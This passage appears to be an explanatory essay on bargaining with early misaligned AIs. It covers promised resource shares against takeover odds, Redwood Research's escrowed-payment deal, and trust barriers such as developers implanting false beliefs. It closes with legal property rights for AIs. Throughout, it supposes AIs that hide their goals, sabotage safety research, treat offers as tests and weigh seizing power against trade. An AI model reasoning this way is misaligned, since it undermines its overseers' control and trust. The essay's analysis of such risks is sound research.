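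Suppose that without a deal, the early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a later AI has 49%, and humans have 50%. If the early AI gives up its own attempt and helps people understand the danger, the later AI's chance falls to 19% and humans' chance rises to 81%. The early AI then gains from any promise of more than 1/81, or about 1.2%, of what humans would control. Humans gain as long as they promise less than 31/81, or about 38%. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the promise would be about 20%. The range of acceptable promises is so wide because the later AI, which loses most from the deal, has no part in the talks.

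Redwood Research imagines a deal in which the AI would admit its real goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. In return, a company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend it on any harmless purpose, such as reflecting on its own values or supporting a cause it likes.

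In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research explains that an AI can make such a deal without being conscious, as long as it changes its behaviour in response to what people offer. Gauthier's theory doesn't require consciousness either, so it could include an AI that feels nothing while leaving out Little, who can suffer but has nothing to trade.

In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden is more cautious about how much people would have to promise. If humans and AIs were two united groups that both valued resources in proportion to their amount, dividing the future between them would be close to a zero-sum game. An AI would refuse any offer worth less than its chance of taking over, and it would discount the offer because people might not keep their word. The table shows how large a share people would have to promise if a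 failed takeover would leave the AI with nothing.

| AI's chance of taking over | If it is sure they will pay | If it sees a 50% chance | If it sees a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | No promise is enough |

In Finnveden's example, people offer an AI half of all future resources. There is a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, and the AI halves the value again because it distrusts its evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5% of future resources to the AI, which might be enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden hesitates to recommend giving up so much.

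Humans can promise AIs a smaller share if that share gives the AIs most of what they want. Suppose AIs value each tenfold increase in resources equally, starting from enough to support one human life. Finnveden uses an estimate that the universe could support 10⁵⁴ lives. If a billion AIs shared a millionth of the universe's resources, each would have enough for 10³⁹ lives. If they shared a tenth, each would have enough for 10⁴⁴. The first 39 tenfold increases are worth about eight times as much as the remaining five, so the AIs would care mainly about getting their millionth. Finnveden thinks that grateful people might well give them this much even without a promise, so the promise would make less difference than one might expect.

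A small share of resources might make more difference to an AI with mixed goals. Suppose half of its utility comes from something that needs few resources, and the other half rises in proportion to its share of all resources. If it is certain to get the first half in a human future, it will attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 50%. Promising it 1% of all resources as well would raise this threshold to 50.5%. That is a small change, but any attempt it prevented would have had about an even chance of succeeding.

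Finnveden also roughly estimated how much the risk of an AI takeover would fall if a leading company promised 10% of its shares to pay AIs. He gave the promise a 15% chance of persuading any given AI to cooperate, and halved that because other AIs might cooperate anyway. He thought cooperation could lower the risk by 17 percentage points in a dangerous situation. After allowing for the chances that AIs would not be scheming, or that people would find out without a deal, he estimated a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points. He cautioned against taking the figure at face value, but thought an effect of that size would justify more work on the idea.

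### Why a good deal might still fail

An AI in a laboratory would find it hard to trust anyone, because its developers can invent the documents it reads, or erase its memory of a negotiation and start again. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that developers can already implant plausible false beliefs in a model by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. An AI that suspected an offer was only a test might keep hiding its goals.

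*A taxonomy* nevertheless regards this problem as less serious than it looks. If people could deceive an AI about everything, nothing it did would help it, so it may as well act as if the world is roughly as it seems. An AI that did AI research for its developers would also have a good idea of what they could fake. They could convince it with evidence that would be harder to forge than to produce honestly.

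Even an AI that believed the offer might expect people to take the payment back. They could freeze its account or change the law, and other humans might object less than they would if the government seized a person's savings. *A taxonomy* therefore suggests irreversible payments that the AI can check and use at once. These would appeal less to an AI that wanted influence over the distant future, the kind most likely to attempt a takeover.

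It is also unclear who has the right to make the offer, since a company cannot bind future governments, let alone all of humanity, to hand over a share of the universe. One commenter expects that governments that took AI risk seriously would strongly object to private negotiations with an AI known to be hostile.

If progress is fast enough, there may also be hardly any time to make a deal. While a company can fully control its AI, it gets the AI's help without offering anything in return. If the AI's abilities then improve in one large jump, the AI may soon be too powerful for the company to offer it enough. In the example with a range from 1.2% to 38%, if a jump raised the early AI's own chance from 1% to 45% at humans' expense, the AI would accept only a promise of more than half of what humans would control.

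These obstacles add to one another, because an AI that doubts people's word demands a larger share. In the same example, people who meant to keep their promise could offer a share of at most 38%. The AI would accept only if it thought there was at least about a 3% chance that they would keep it. So a deal with a very weak AI could work even if the AI trusted people very little. An AI that started with a 10% chance of taking over, again at humans' expense, would need to trust people much more.

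### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal way to make promises to AIs credible. They use game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and AIs are likely to end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side tries to destroy the other or permanently deprive it of power, leaving both much worse off. They propose giving AIs the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, which corporations have. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both.

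Repeated trade gives each side something to lose. Suppose trade with humans is worth 3 a year to an AI, and the AI values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. Seizing everything would bring it 40 at once but end the trade. Unending trade is worth 3/0.05, or 60, so the AI prefers peace. If the AI had no property rights, people could take its 3 every year, and it would no longer have this reason not to seize everything. A series of small trades also needs less trust than one large promise, as in Binmore's example of two criminals.

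By the same calculation, the arrangement would fail if the AI built machines that did most of what it had been paying people to do. If trade with people were then worth only 1 a year, future trade would be worth 20, and the AI would gain more by seizing the 40. Humans could still be safe if by then the AI also stood to lose a lot by seizing everything, perhaps because other AIs owned property too and would defend the law that protected it. But those AIs would have to see an attack on human property as a threat to their own, and they might instead agree on a law that protected only AIs.
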